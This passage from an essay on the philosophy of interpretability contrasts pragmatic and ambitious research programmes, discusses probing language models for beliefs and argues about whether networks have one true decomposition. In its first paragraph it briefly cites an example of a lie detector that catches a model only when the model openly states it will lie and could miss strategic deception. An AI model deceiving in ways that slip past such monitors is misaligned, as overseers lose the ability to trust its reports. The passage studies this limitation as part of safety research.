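The pragmatic view sets the weakest requirement for approximate truth, since a description can be useful without matching any of the model's steps. It also sensibly answers the team's question about error, because 2 per cent is small for deciding how many staff are needed and large for preventing fraud. But success on a task is established only for the conditions in which someone tested it. Google DeepMind's post gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly writes that it should lie. The detector could do very well on a test and still miss strategic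 deception.

Leo Gao's reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. Gao argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and that researchers are finding simpler circuits that match their networks more rigorously. This goal requires at least what Smolensky calls refinement, where the network's equations explain why the description works and where it fails. The refund shop would need something like that before it could trust an edit. Nanda is much less hopeful and, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

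Researchers hadn't settled the matter by late 2026. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes research on mechanisms as still "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six approaches and propose a common framework for evaluating claims from any of them. They list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk and the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem.

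Williams and colleagues think philosophers can help with such standards. They describe how researchers claimed to have found a language model's beliefs by training classifiers to predict from its activations whether a statement was true. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the classifiers worked poorly on new kinds of statements, and that a state counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Other researchers then built better datasets and changed the activations to see whether the model's answers changed too. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for belief that a model can meet to varying degrees, so a description such as "the model believes this" can be partly right.

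Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, make predictions and intervene, so different decompositions may suit different purposes. This is close to Dennett's view that the same data can contain more than one real pattern. This view works well for descriptions at different levels, such as "the model checks whether the purchase is recent" and a detailed account of the units that do the checking. But it doesn't let us accept both "only the date matters" and "only the label matters", because they predict different results when we change the date and keep the label.
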